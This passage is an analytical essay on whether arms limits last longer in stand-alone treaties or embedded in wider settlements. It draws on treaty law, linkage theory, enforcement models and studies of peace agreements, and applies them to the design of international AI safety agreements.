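# Stand-alone and embedded arms-control provisions: which last longer, and what this means for AI safety agreements

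## Two ways to set a limit, and what counts as lasting

Arms control is the practice by which states agree to limit their weapons, forces or military activities. Some limits stand in a treaty of their own. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of ground-launched missiles and settled nothing else. Other limits are part of a larger agreement. The peace treaties after the First World War capped the forces of the defeated states, but also redrew their borders and imposed reparations. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert 2024) lists both kinds among 22 European agreements reached since 1919. The question here is which design lasts longer, especially when the wider political process around it runs into trouble. Governments that want to limit dangerous AI systems face the same choice, because they could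 negotiate an AI safety agreement by itself or as part of a deal on trade or security.

### The designs

A *stand-alone agreement* limits weapons or technology, has its own text, entry into force and exit terms, and is not conditional on any wider settlement. An *embedded provision* is a limit that forms part of a wider peace, security or trade settlement and depends on it legally or politically. A *separable instrument* falls between the two. Negotiators agree the limit within the wider settlement but give it its own text, body or timetable so that it can continue if other parts fail.

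Whether an arms protocol is separable from the settlement it accompanies depends on the wording that negotiators choose on entry into force, exit and breach. Counting documents is a poor way to tell, because the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies how states make and end treaties, allows a single treaty to be made up of "two or more related instruments". A protocol with its own cover page and signatures can therefore legally be part of the same treaty as the settlement.

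### Four kinds of dependence

The hard test for any of these designs is a *stall*, when the wider political process stops advancing but nobody has formally ended it. A stall's effect on a limit varies with how the limit depends on the settlement.

The simplest way to make an arms limit depend on a wider settlement is to put both in one treaty. The limit is then an article of the peace or trade treaty, takes effect when the treaty does, and shares its exit clause. If talks on the remaining issues stop, the article still binds every party because the treaty is still in force. But a party that leaves the treaty is no longer bound by the limit either.

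Governments may also refuse to ratify a limit with its own text, or to let it enter into force, until some outside event happens. NATO governments would not ratify the 1999 adapted version of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) until Russia removed its troops from Georgia and Moldova. The adapted treaty never entered into force, and Lippert traces the unwinding of the original CFE Treaty to that failure.

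A fixed sequence of steps ties the limit to the settlement's timetable. Suppose state A must put its heavy weapons into storage, state B must then release prisoners, and A must then destroy the stored weapons. If one step stalls, the later steps stall too. If B never releases the prisoners, A has already made a concession by storing its weapons, but it can claim with some justification that it does not yet have to destroy them.

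*Linkage* means making progress or compliance on one issue depend on conduct on another, and governments can do this even when the treaty has no clause connecting the two. SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet treaty on strategic arms, had no clause about Afghanistan, yet President Carter asked the Senate to delay its consent after Soviet troops invaded that country. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, and gave Western support for Ukraine among its reasons. A stand-alone text removes written dependence on other issues, but whether it also weakens unwritten linkage is an empirical question.

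### Three measures of durability

A limit can last in *legal force* (it still binds the parties), in *compliance* (they still keep to it), or in *verification* (they still have working means to check on each other). It often lasts in one sense but not another. After February 2023, New START remained in force and Russia said it would respect the numerical ceilings, but no inspections took place. SALT II never entered into force, though both governments broadly kept to its limits for several years.

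Lippert combines such differences into a single score between 0 and 1 for each of his 22 agreements, using factors such as the number of years in effect, whether the parties still implement it, and whether they went to war and why. By this measure, 13 succeeded, four failed and five fell in between. He acknowledges that some agreements may look successful only because they are young, and that the peace agreements after the Second World War held for reasons mostly unrelated to arms control. His named factors do not include verification, so an agreement could score well even if nobody checked compliance. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, also considers a looser standard, under which the Minsk agreements for eastern Ukraine would count as a success because they may have made a Russian invasion less likely. He finds that this "strains credibility" because Russia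 invaded anyway.

### When one part of a treaty fails

Three articles of the Vienna Convention determine whether one part of a settlement can remain in force after another ends. They apply to written treaties between states, so they do not cover a pact with a rebel movement or a company, or a political declaration not meant to be legally binding. The International Court of Justice (1997), the main court of the United Nations, held that Articles 60 to 62 reflect customary law in many respects. Customary law also binds states that never joined the Convention, such as the United States.

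*Article 44, on separability,* starts from the treaty as a whole. In the text as the FCDO (1980), Britain's foreign ministry, printed it, a state that uses an exit right must leave the entire treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise. The same presumption covers a state that has some other legal ground for ending or suspending its obligations, such as a fundamental change of circumstances. If the ground concerns particular clauses only, the state must confine itself to those clauses and leave the rest standing, but only on three conditions:

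- the clauses are separable from the rest in their application;
- acceptance of them was not an essential basis of the other party's consent to the whole treaty;
- continued performance of the rest would not be unjust.

The Convention grew out of the 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists. The draft had only the conditions on separate application and consent. In its commentary, the Commission called the integrity of the treaty "the primary rule".

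The condition about consent matters most. Suppose that A accepts a cap on its missiles and B opens its market in return, all in one treaty. Years later B has a ground for escaping the trade clauses. A agreed to the cap in return for market access, so B cannot drop the trade clauses and still hold A to the cap. B has to challenge the whole treaty, including the cap. The more each side's consent depended on the exchange, the harder it is to separate the two halves. Germany's Reichsgericht applied similar reasoning in *Bremen v. Prussia*, a 1920s case that the International Law Commission cites. One party wanted release from certain restrictive clauses of an agreement to exchange territory. The court refused to apply the doctrine of changed circumstances to those clauses alone because they had been an essential part of the exchange.

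Negotiators can settle exit rights in one sentence, because the treaty's own terms override the presumption. They might write that a party may leave the trade chapter but will remain bound by the missile cap. If they write nothing and a dispute follows, the answer depends on the subject matter of the clauses, the negotiating record and the circumstances in which the parties signed.

*Article 60, on material breach,* allows a party to a two-party treaty to respond to the other's material breach by terminating the treaty or suspending it "in whole or in part", and the three conditions of Article 44 do not apply. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. So if B breaks an essential trade clause, A may suspend its missile cap in response. The provision broken need not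 be the central one. The International Law Commission chose the word "material" over "fundamental" because an ancillary provision may have persuaded a party to sign. Inspection rights are a likely example in an arms agreement.

If A and B had put the cap and the trade terms in two separate treaties, A would have no such right. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube, and in May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was terminating the treaty. It argued, among other grounds, that Czechoslovakia had breached other conventions and general international law. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that only a material breach of the treaty itself entitles the other party to terminate it. Breaches of other rules may justify countermeasures, which are steps a wronged state takes in response that would otherwise be unlawful, but they are not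 grounds for ending the treaty. The clearest legal advantage of a stand-alone arms treaty is therefore that a dispute over the peace settlement or the trade deal is not a ground for terminating it.

In practice, the advantage of a stand-alone treaty is smaller than it looks. Even inside a wider settlement, a minor violation does not free the other side. In the International Court of Justice's *Application of Interim Accord* (2011), Greece had promised not to object to what is now North Macedonia joining international organisations. Greece objected to its entry into NATO and pointed to breaches by the other side. According to Judge Simma's separate opinion (Simma 2011), the Court found a single breach, which was not material and had stopped after Greece complained, and Greece had not shown that its objection had any factual connection with the breaches it alleged. A stand-alone arms treaty,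 meanwhile, usually has a withdrawal clause, which a government can use to leave over an unrelated quarrel without proving any breach. The International Law Commission noted that states which denounce treaties have often decided to do so "for quite other reasons" and allege a violation as a pretext.

When a party breaches a multilateral treaty, a state specially affected by the breach may ordinarily suspend the treaty only towards the violator. The International Law Commission saw that this fails for disarmament, because a state cannot rearm against one violator while remaining disarmed towards everyone else. Article 60 therefore lets any party suspend its own obligations towards all the others when one party's breach radically changes the position of every party. As a result, one serious violation could lead to the collapse of a multilateral limit, whether it is stand-alone or embedded.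 States might not use this right, however. Lippert argues that withdrawal is a reasonable answer to a rival's substantial violation when the agreement works like a contract between adversaries, but often counterproductive when the agreement is a universal ban, as with chemical weapons.

Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, bears most directly on a peace process that has gone wrong. A state may invoke it only if circumstances that existed when the treaty was concluded have changed fundamentally, the parties did not foresee the change, those circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Hungary argued that the political upheaval since 1977 met this test. The International Court of Justice disagreed because the treaty was about energy, flood control and navigation, and the political conditions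 of the time were not linked closely enough to those purposes to have been an essential basis of consent.

By the same reasoning, a party to an embedded provision has the better argument. If a state accepted a demilitarised border as one step towards peace, the prospect of peace may well have been an essential basis of its consent. The state would still have to show that nobody foresaw the trouble, and a stalled peace process is easy to foresee. The International Law Commission also thought its definition strict enough to exclude cases where a government had merely changed its policy. It expected the rule to matter seldom or never for treaties that a party can end by giving notice, which include most arms treaties with a withdrawal clause.

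Disuse alone does not end a treaty either. The International Law Commission took the view that disuse ends a treaty only when the conduct of all the parties shows that they consent to ending it, and the International Court of Justice held that the 1977 treaty survived although both sides had failed to comply with it. Under Article 63, breaking off diplomatic relations leaves treaty obligations intact unless those relations are indispensable for applying the treaty. The Convention leaves the effect of war open, but the Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties* later proposed that the subject matter of some treaties implies that they continue, in whole or in part, during armed conflict. A stall is therefore unlikely to end an embedded limit legally, but is more likely to disrupt compliance and verification.

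### The selection effect

The law cannot show how long limits survive in practice, and the historical record is hard to read because states do not choose designs at random. Suppose two rivals fought a war last year, and neither government will pull back its artillery until they have also agreed on the border and the prisoners. They end up with an embedded provision. Two other rivals are at peace and want to save money on warships, so they sign a stand-alone naval treaty. If the naval treaty lasts thirty years and the artillery limit three, the difference may have nothing to do with design, because the artillery limit was the harder case from the start. This distortion, which arises because states fit the design to the difficulty of the problem, is called a *selection effect*.

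The distortion can also run the other way, as Lippert's figures show. Five of his agreements are purely peacetime deals to balance armaments: the Washington and London naval treaties, the Anglo-German naval treaty of 1935, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the CFE Treaty. None scores above 0.6 for success, whereas five of six agreements that demilitarised an area as part of a ceasefire score a full 1. Lippert does not sort agreements into stand-alone and embedded, but peacetime deals tend to stand alone and ceasefire terms tend to belong to a broader attempt at peace. The scores may therefore overstate how much embedding helps limits last, because the peacetime deals had a harder task. All five capped the national arsenals of great-power rivals, while none of the six ceasefire agreements capped a national arsenal and three of them involved no great-power rivalry.

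Selection bias may not run in the same direction even within one negotiation. Diplomats may detach the most contentious limit so that disagreement over it cannot block the settlement, or detach the easiest one because they can finish it quickly. Comparing limits from the same settlement removes part of the problem, since the parties and the moment are the same, but negotiators still had reasons for choosing which limit to detach.

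## Arguments and models of tying issues together

Diplomats and strategists have long disagreed about whether rivals must settle their political quarrel before they can limit their weapons. Those who think so want limits to wait for a settlement or form part of one, while their opponents want limits that can stand alone. Economists have used formal models to study the narrower question of whether two governments that cooperate on several issues can sustain one agreement covering everything better than several separate ones.

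### Politics first

French governments between the world wars made the best-known early case for dealing with political issues before disarmament. Germany had over 60 million people and France about 40 million, so equal armaments would have left France weaker in a long war. France therefore wanted other powers to promise help against an attack before it would reduce its army, a policy known as "security first". In 1924 Prime Minister Édouard Herriot urged the League of Nations to take up arbitration, security and disarmament in that order. That year's Geneva Protocol tied the three together. Members would submit disputes to arbitration and help the victims of aggression, but these duties would begin only when a conference had adopted a plan for reducing armaments. Britain rejected the Protocol in 1925, so neither the guarantees nor the reductions took effect.

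The French had a serious point, because a state that scraps its guns gives up something at once, while an ally's promise is worth something only if the ally keeps it years later.

The strategist Colin Gray took the argument further in *House of Cards* (1992). David Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) reports that Gray often said arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily agree on limits with Britain or France, but has no use for them. It needs limits on its adversaries' weapons, but adversaries will not accept them because they want different things. Trachtenberg, a former US defence official, applies this to China and Russia. He thinks both are building up their forces to displace the United States as the leading power, so any limit that mattered would defeat their aims. He treats weapons as a symptom of mistrust, quoting Ronald Reagan's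 remark that "we're armed because we mistrust each other". He also points out that the largest Soviet build-up of weapons able to destroy American nuclear forces came after the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which American officials had expected to make such weapons less attractive.

Trachtenberg's conclusion that governments with different goals cannot reach a worthwhile deal is doubtful. Two governments can want opposite world orders and still both prefer to have fewer missiles within a few minutes' flight of their capitals. He cites Moscow's violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as evidence, but that treaty lasted about three decades before the United States withdrew. His argument also does not support embedding limits in a settlement, because he sees no settlement with Moscow or Beijing that could contain them. He advises Washington to keep talking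 without negotiating.

The historian James Cameron also gives politics priority but draws a more hopeful conclusion. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that arms control worked in the 1960s and 1970s as "one tool in a broader political process of accommodation". His clearest example is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The treaty made it much harder for states without nuclear weapons to develop them, and West Germany was the one that worried Soviet leaders most. While discussing the ban, American and Soviet officials reached an unwritten understanding that West Germany would have less reason to seek the bomb if the Soviet Union left West Berlin alone, and would be wise to stay non-nuclear if it wanted West Berlin to stay safe. An American commitment to keep troops in Germany gave West Germany another reason to comply, since building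 a bomb would have put that commitment at risk. Cameron calls these arrangements a "web of understandings", a phrase he takes from the historian Marc Trachtenberg.

The treaty did not mention Berlin. It had its own text and exit clause, and it is still in force even though German reunification ended the Berlin question in 1990. So a political bargain can help produce an arms limit without becoming a legal condition of it. Cameron himself repeats the theorist Hedley Bull's warning that it would be foolhardy to make arms control responsible for every dimension of world order.

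### Limits first

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that adversaries can share an interest in restraint even while they remain in conflict. As Cameron summarises their reasoning in *Negotiating Primacy*, nuclear missiles are so fast and destructive that the side that fires first in a war can destroy much of the other's arsenal and so suffer less itself. Each side therefore keeps its forces ready to fire first or, failing that, to be "a close second". In a crisis, each may then attack only because it expects the other to. Schelling and Halperin thought hardly anything could be as "tragically ironic" as a war that began this way.

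Two governments can want to reduce the danger of a surprise attack without trusting each other or giving up any political claim. They can agree to favour weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, and to limit very accurate missiles or defences that would make a first strike more tempting. Such limits are more valuable to them when their relations are worse, because friendly states do not fear a surprise attack from each other.

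*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes people who want arms control to produce stability from those who want disarmament and those who want military advantage. The first group sees the danger in the technical features of weapons, so it prefers stand-alone agreements that are "self-contained, mutually beneficial, and timeless". The other two groups tend to treat each agreement as one part of a longer campaign.

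But rivals may not agree on which weapons are dangerous. Cameron finds that in the strategic arms talks of the 1980s, both governments appealed to stability but meant different things by it. Washington called large Soviet land-based missiles destabilising and defended its own missile-defence programme. Moscow wanted limits on that programme and on accurate new American missiles. The treaty they signed in 1991, START I, was much closer to the American position, and Cameron reads it more as a success for the stronger side than as the result of a shared view. Because the Cold War was nearly over by then, START I is also poor evidence that rivals can agree on limits before their political relations improve. The 1972 agreements are better evidence, because the rivalry continued for nearly two decades after them. But even Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had gone wrong since 1972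 by counting weapons and neglecting how they were changing.

### Linkage as leverage

President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger acted on a third view, that the United States should use Soviet interest in an arms agreement to obtain better Soviet conduct elsewhere. Nixon wrote to his senior officials in February 1969 that real cooperation in one place could not last alongside confrontation in another. In his memoir *White House Years* (1979), Kissinger distinguished linkage that a diplomat creates deliberately, by using one issue as leverage on another, from linkage that exists in fact, because a great power's conduct in one region affects how others judge it everywhere. If he was right about the second form, legislators and voters will still connect issues that negotiators have separated on paper. Carter's delay of SALT II over Afghanistan fits this description.

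The first test of linkage as leverage was Vietnam. Nixon and Kissinger hoped that the prospect of nuclear talks would lead Moscow to press North Vietnam to settle. According to Cameron's 2020 essay, their pressure on Moscow and Hanoi produced little. Meanwhile, opinion at home turned against military spending, and in August 1969 the Senate approved funds for Nixon's missile-defence system by just one vote. By late 1970 the arms talks had stalled too. Nixon needed a success, so the White House sped up the arms talks, and he signed the first agreements in May 1972 while the war continued. The plan depended on Moscow wanting an arms deal more than Washington did. Once Nixon badly wanted one himself, he could no longer credibly threaten to withhold it over Vietnam.

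Kissinger and Nixon had more success with an ally. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) describes how they got Japan to restrict its textile exports by tying this to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since 1945. Yet they refused to link security and textiles in a similar way with Taiwan, though they had comparable leverage and American producers faced a comparable threat. Musgrave concludes that a president's ability to keep issues separate may matter more than the ability to link them.

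### How a package makes or blocks a bargain

Linkage can also help both sides. Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett set out the basic logic in 1979, and *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements* (Long, Richardson and Stähler, 2019) restates it. Suppose that a missile limit would make state A better off by 5 and state B worse off by 2, and that a trade agreement would do the reverse. B would reject the missile limit on its own and A would reject the trade agreement, but if they sign both, each gains 3. The package is useful because neither state can pay the other for its consent.

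The 1972 agreements came from this kind of exchange. The Soviet Union mainly wanted to limit missile defences, where American technology was ahead, and the United States wanted to stop the growth of Soviet offensive missiles. In May 1971 they agreed to deal with both issues, and they then signed a permanent treaty on defences and a five-year agreement on offensive launchers. Negotiators can therefore trade concessions across issues without giving them the same duration.

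Musgrave shows that a package can work even when both issues are deadlocked. In a simplified version of his example, a legislature wants two policies set at 100, a foreign government wants both at 0, and each can veto any change. The first policy now stands at 75 and the second at 25. Moving either one alone would harm one of the players, who would veto it. A president who wants both at 50 can propose moving them there together. Musgrave measures dissatisfaction as the straight-line distance on a graph with one policy on each axis, so each player starts about 79 points from its ideal and ends about 71 away, and both accept. The result depends on this measure, which treats one large gap and one small gap as worse than two medium gaps with the same total. If each player instead added up its two distances, the total would be 100 before and after, and neither would gain.

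James Sebenius studied what happens when negotiators add or remove issues, and noted that adding one can also prevent an agreement that was otherwise possible. According to the economist Sophia Vaaßen, Tollison and Willett stressed that linking issues takes more effort when many parties, or many interests within each party, are involved.

The Reykjavik summit of October 1986 shows how a package can block agreement. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered to halve strategic nuclear weapons and to remove American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted both sides to keep to the ABM Treaty for ten years and to confine tests of space-based defences to the laboratory. He insisted that the offers and conditions were one package. Reagan would not accept the laboratory limit on his Strategic Defense Initiative, so the summit ended without an agreement, even on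 the missiles in Europe, which the two leaders had nearly settled.

As an illustration, suppose that the intermediate-range limit and the strategic cuts were each worth 3 to both sides, and that the limit on defences was worth 4 to Moscow but minus 10 to Washington. The whole package would be worth 10 to Moscow and minus 4 to Washington, so Washington would reject it, and both sides would go without the two limits they wanted.

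Gorbachev had a good reason for tying strategic cuts to missile defence. A defence that could not stop a full Soviet attack might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike, and deep cuts would reduce that number further. The intermediate-range missiles had much less to do with defences in space, and he used them mainly as leverage. On 28 February 1987 he announced that he would sign a separate agreement on them, and the two leaders signed the INF Treaty that December. Untying the issue removed a condition that Reagan would not meet, but Soviet concessions also helped produce the treaty. Moscow gave up its remaining missiles of this type in Asia and accepted intrusive inspections. Agreement on strategic cuts took until 1991, and Moscow had by then stopped insisting on a simultaneous agreement about defences.

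A package can also be harder to conclude because governments expect it to last. James Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models cooperation as bargaining followed by enforcement. When governments care more about the future, an agreement is easier to enforce because they have more to lose by breaking it. But they will also live with its terms for longer, so they have more reason to hold out for better ones.

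### A model of enforcement

No world government enforces treaties, so a durable agreement usually has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) studied this problem among firms that compete in several markets and might collude in all of them. *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 2001) adapted the idea to governments. In Spagnolo's model, two countries face the same set of issues repeatedly. On each issue, a country does better in the short run by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate.

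In the core of the model, keeping a limit is worth c to a government in every period. If the government cheats, it gains t once and nothing after that, because the other side stops cooperating. Let d be the weight the government gives to the next period relative to the present one, so that a benefit of 10 next period counts as 8 today when d is 0.8. Keeping the limit forever is then worth c + dc + d²c + ... = c/(1-d). The limit holds if t is at most c/(1-d).

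With d at 0.8, lasting compliance is worth five times c. The table applies this to several cases with invented payoffs.

| Case | Value of complying | Gain from cheating | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak arms limit alone (c = 1, t = 7) | 5 | 7 | No |
| Trade deal alone (c = 3, t = 8) | 15 | 8 | Yes |
| Weak arms limit tied to trade deal | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| Sound arms limit alone (c = 1.5, t = 7) | 7.5 | 7 | Yes |
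| Trade deal alone after its benefit falls (c = 1, t = 8) | 5 | 8 | No |
| Sound arms limit tied to weakened trade deal | 12.5 | 15 | No |

The first three rows show the case for tying. The weak arms limit fails on its own because cheating brings 7 and compliance only 5. Keeping the trade deal is worth 15 and breaking it 8, which leaves a surplus of 7. If the governments agree that a breach of either part will end both, a government that cheats at all may as well cheat on both, because the punishment is the same. Cheating on both brings 15, but complying with both brings 20, so the government complies. Spagnolo calls the surplus on the trade side slack enforcing power, and linkage uses it to enforce the arms limit. He concludes that, in his basic model, a single "grand international agreement" is best.

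The last three rows show the reverse. This arms limit would survive alone, though narrowly. Then the trade deal loses most of its value, perhaps because one country finds another supplier, and its c falls from 3 to 1. Compliance with the package is now worth 12.5, less than the 15 from cheating on both parts, so the package collapses and the arms limit ends too. With two separate agreements, the governments would have lost only the trade deal. The spread of a failure or dispute from one part of a relationship to another is called *spillover*.

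The governments can prevent this by agreeing that a breach of the trade terms will end only the trade terms. A government that cheats on trade then gains 8 and keeps an arms limit worth 7.5, for a total of 15.5. This beats cheating on both for 15, so the arms limit survives. They could still provide that a breach of the arms limit ends both parts. With the payoffs in the first three rows, this one-sided rule also sustains the weak arms limit while the trade deal lasts, because full compliance at 20 still beats every way of cheating. If the trade deal fails, the arms limit survives only if it can stand alone. Negotiators could write such a rule into the clauses on breach and exit, or give the arms limit its own separable instrument.

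Spagnolo favours one grand agreement because his model assumes that the payoffs are known and stay the same, so the trade deal never loses its value after signature, and because it leaves out the cost of negotiating and administering a complicated agreement. He acknowledges that governments seem to think it best to keep issues apart, and notes that they even have separate agreements on ozone-destroying gases and on whales.

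Tying also makes cooperation on the stronger issue harder to sustain. Alone, the trade deal in the example holds as long as its c is at least 1.6. Tied to the weak arms limit, it needs a c of at least 2, because part of its value now goes to restraining cheating on arms. In *Trade policy, cross-border externalities and lobbies*, Nuno Limão similarly finds that linking two policies that are independent in a government's calculations strengthens cooperation on one at the expense of the other. A trade ministry may therefore have good reason to resist adding an arms limit to its treaty.

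Tying identical issues together adds nothing. Suppose two weak arms limits each have c = 1 and t = 7. Complying with both is worth 10 and cheating on both brings 14, so the package fails just as each limit did alone. Likewise, two limits that would each hold alone still hold when tied. Neubauer (1999) explains the same point in Bernheim and Whinston's model, where if firms and markets are all alike, no market has spare enforcement power that could be used in another. An arms limit therefore gains little from being tied to another limit that is equally tempting to break. It needs to be tied to an issue that both sides value highly and have little reason to cheat on.

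This changes if the issues affect each other. Spagnolo calls two issues substitutes when success on one makes success on the other less valuable. Tying then helps more, because a country that cheats on both at once gains less than the sum of the two temptations, and losing cooperation on both hurts it more. When issues are complements, cheating on both at once gains a country more than cheating on each separately, as it may for a state that breaks a missile limit while blocking inspections. Spagnolo finds that governments can sometimes do better here by handing each issue to an independent agency, so that no single decision-maker can break both promises at once. He models these agencies on central banks, but few governments would give an agency that much independence over weapons.

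### When the value of the deal can change

Long and colleagues drop the assumption of fixed payoffs. In their model, two countries sign agreements on two issues and only later learn whether each will turn out well or badly for them. Either country can then leave. The model assumes "the impossibility of partial exit", meaning that a country that has signed a single package cannot drop one part and keep the rest. Their example is Britain's departure from the European Union, since many in Britain would have liked to keep free trade in goods and give up free movement of labour.

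Suppose that each of two issues has an 80% chance of turning out well for each of two countries, independently. A separate agreement on one issue survives only if it turns out well for both countries, which happens 64% of the time. If the issues are packaged together and a good result on one outweighs a bad result on the other, a country leaves only if both issues turn out badly for it. That has a 4% chance, so the package survives about 92% of the time. But if a bad result outweighs a good one, a country stays only if both issues turn out well for it. The package then survives about 41% of the time, which makes it less likely to last than a separate agreement on either issue.

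A package can last longer than separate agreements and still be worth less to its members. In the 92% case, countries sometimes stay in an agreement that harms them on one issue because they would lose too much on the other by leaving. If a good result is worth 10 and a bad one −2, each country can expect about 14.6 from the package and 12.8 from two separate agreements. If a bad result is worth −9, the package's expected value falls to 11.9, while that of the separate agreements stays at 12.8. Long and colleagues conclude that separate agreements are preferable when uncertainty is large enough, and that it is a poor idea to combine an issue likely to succeed with one likely to fail.

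The advantage of the package depends on the two issues going wrong at different times. If a breakdown in relations spoils both issues for a country at once, neither gives it a reason to stay. With the same 80% chance, a package whose two parts always turn out alike for a given country survives 64% of the time, no better than a separate agreement. Stähler and Vaaßen (2025), in *Take one or more at a time?*, extend the model to shocks shared by the countries and find that these make separate agreements relatively more attractive. A stalled peace process is plausibly such a shock, since it lowers what both governments expect from every part of the settlement.

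Large packages can be less likely to survive than their individual parts. Suppose a settlement has five parts that fail independently, each with a 90% chance of surviving, and the failure of any part ends the whole settlement. The chance that all five survive is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so an arms limit with a 90% chance alone has a 59% chance inside the settlement. To make up the difference, tying the parts together would have to raise each part's own chance to about 98%. If the parts are not independent and one event would end them all, the package can be as likely to survive as a single part. The calculation also applies only if the failure of one part ends the whole settlement, which depends on the exit and breach clauses.

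### More than two countries

A multilateral agreement also raises the problem of who joins. In *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*, Conconi (2001) considers countries that could cooperate on both trade and pollution. Under one rule, which she calls conditionality, a country may join the trade agreement only if it also joins the environmental one. This is likely to help when pollution controls cost little compared with the gains from trade, because few countries will give up those gains to avoid the controls. When controls are costly, a country may prefer to stay out of both agreements, and the members can then lose a trading partner without gaining its cooperation on pollution.

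The opposite rule, which forbids countries to use trade sanctions over pollution, removes a punishment. Conconi finds that it can still help broad cooperation in some cases by making narrower deals harder to sustain. She does not recommend either rule in general. Carraro and Marchiori (2003), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, add that governments voting beforehand would not always choose to link two negotiations. Linkage may bring more countries into the agreement on which they are tempted to free-ride, but reduce membership in the agreement meant to attract them.

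### What models cannot show

Every payoff in the examples above is invented, and nobody can measure the real ones well. A general staff might value secretly keeping a missile force ten times as highly as the treasury would. The results are sensitive to such differences. The sound arms limit in the table holds by only half a point, and would fail on its own if d were 0.78 instead of 0.8. Negotiators can use a model to work out what they would have to believe about the payoffs for a package to make sense, but not to check whether those beliefs are true.

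Spagnolo's model also assumes that each government knows the other's payoffs and sees every breach. Real governments misread each other, and their mistakes do more damage in a package where any breach ends everything. If each of two issues produces one false accusation every twenty years, the package faces an accusation nearly one year in ten. Governments may also doubt that the punishment will come, because ending a good trade deal over an arms violation hurts the country that ends it. Spagnolo argues that little would change if the punishment were temporary, but in the first example above, the threat is strong enough only if both sides would give up the whole package for at least six periods. A government that expects its rival's exporters to demand trade back after two periods will not be deterred.

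The exporters are one example of a wider gap in these models, most of which treat a country as one person with one set of interests. That can be very misleading. Nixon, for example, pursued the textile deal against the advice of his own economic advisers and the State Department, and he needed the 1972 agreements partly because Congress would not pay for the alternative. Leaders also leave office, so an election can suddenly change how much weight a government gives to the future. Finding out how often linkage succeeds despite these problems requires data, but *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) found that nobody had tested it directly beyond a few case studies.

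## What statistical studies of agreements show

No study found so far directly tests whether stand-alone agreements or embedded provisions last longer. Scholars of peace settlements collect agreements that end wars, in which nearly every arms limit is embedded, while scholars of arms control collect weapons treaties and usually leave out wider settlements. Each group has many examples of one design and few of the other. Lippert's 22 European agreements come closest to a mixed sample, but he does not sort them by design.

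### Reaching an agreement

Poast tested whether linkage helps negotiators reach a deal, using European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. To compare successful talks with failed ones, he collected data on failed negotiations and added them to an existing database of alliances. He then matched talks in which a government offered trade concessions with similar talks in which no government did. The offers substantially raised the chance of agreement.

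Poast's result supports the argument that adding an issue can secure a deal that would fail by itself. But governments negotiating an alliance expect to be on the same side, while arms limits are usually agreed between rivals. Matching also cannot correct for factors the researcher does not observe. For example, a government might offer trade concessions only after its diplomats report that the talks are going well. The result also concerns only whether governments signed, not whether trade offers made the alliances last.

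### Agreements that end wars

Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, asked whether the terms of an agreement affect how long peace lasts after a war. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that peace will break down at each moment, given that it has lasted until then. The method can include cease-fires that still hold, because a peace that has survived for 20 years counts as having lasted at least that long. Small differences in risk add up over time. In a hypothetical case, if a measure cuts the yearly risk of war from 10% to 5%, the chance that peace survives ten years rises from 35% to 60%.

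Fortna found that stronger agreements went with longer peace, even after she controlled for how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war had been, how strong the two sides were and other conditions that affect the prospects for peace. The measures that mattered included demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees from outside powers, peacekeepers, and joint commissions that settle disputes. Sceptics say that terms only reflect how likely peace was anyway, since enemies who intend to stop fighting are also more willing to sign a strong agreement. Fortna's controls deal with much of this selection effect, though no control can capture what leaders privately intend.

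A demilitarised zone is an arms limit, and in a cease-fire it usually comes with several of the other measures. According to Lippert, Fortna's later book *Peace Time* (2004) concludes that narrow cease-fires and agreements dealing only with arms control "do not help maintain the peace", while third-party guarantees, peacekeeping and more intensive diplomacy do.

This is the best statistical support for embedding, but Fortna measured how long peace lasted, and an arms limit can fail while peace continues. Two armies might both gradually return to a demilitarised zone without fighting. Her cases are also states that had just fought each other. If they agree on where to put their artillery but leave the border in dispute, it is not surprising that the artillery clause alone fails to prevent another war. The finding provides little evidence about a treaty like the one on intermediate-range missiles,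 which two governments at peace signed to reduce a specific danger.

Researchers know less about disarmament after civil wars. In *Costly Concessions*, Palik (2025) examined 292 peace agreements from 1975 to 2021. Only 78 contained a full programme of disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration, in which fighters hand in their weapons, leave their units and get help returning to civilian life. She coded 12 features of these provisions, covering whom they included and how robust, precise and coercive they were. Third parties had a role in 62% of the provisions, and 55% set up a national commission to run the programme. Only 11% mentioned women connected with armed groups.

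Palik's features describe what negotiators wrote, not whether the fighters disarmed or stayed disarmed. Rivera Celestino and Palik (2025), in *DDR provisions in peace agreements*, note that a lack of systematic data has limited knowledge of how such programmes affect peace. All 78 provisions are embedded, so the sample contains no stand-alone agreements for comparison. If researchers added the date each programme stopped, they could still check whether programmes with a national commission survived a stall more often than those without one. A commission gives disarmament its own body, which is one feature of a separable instrument.

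### Treaties about weapons alone

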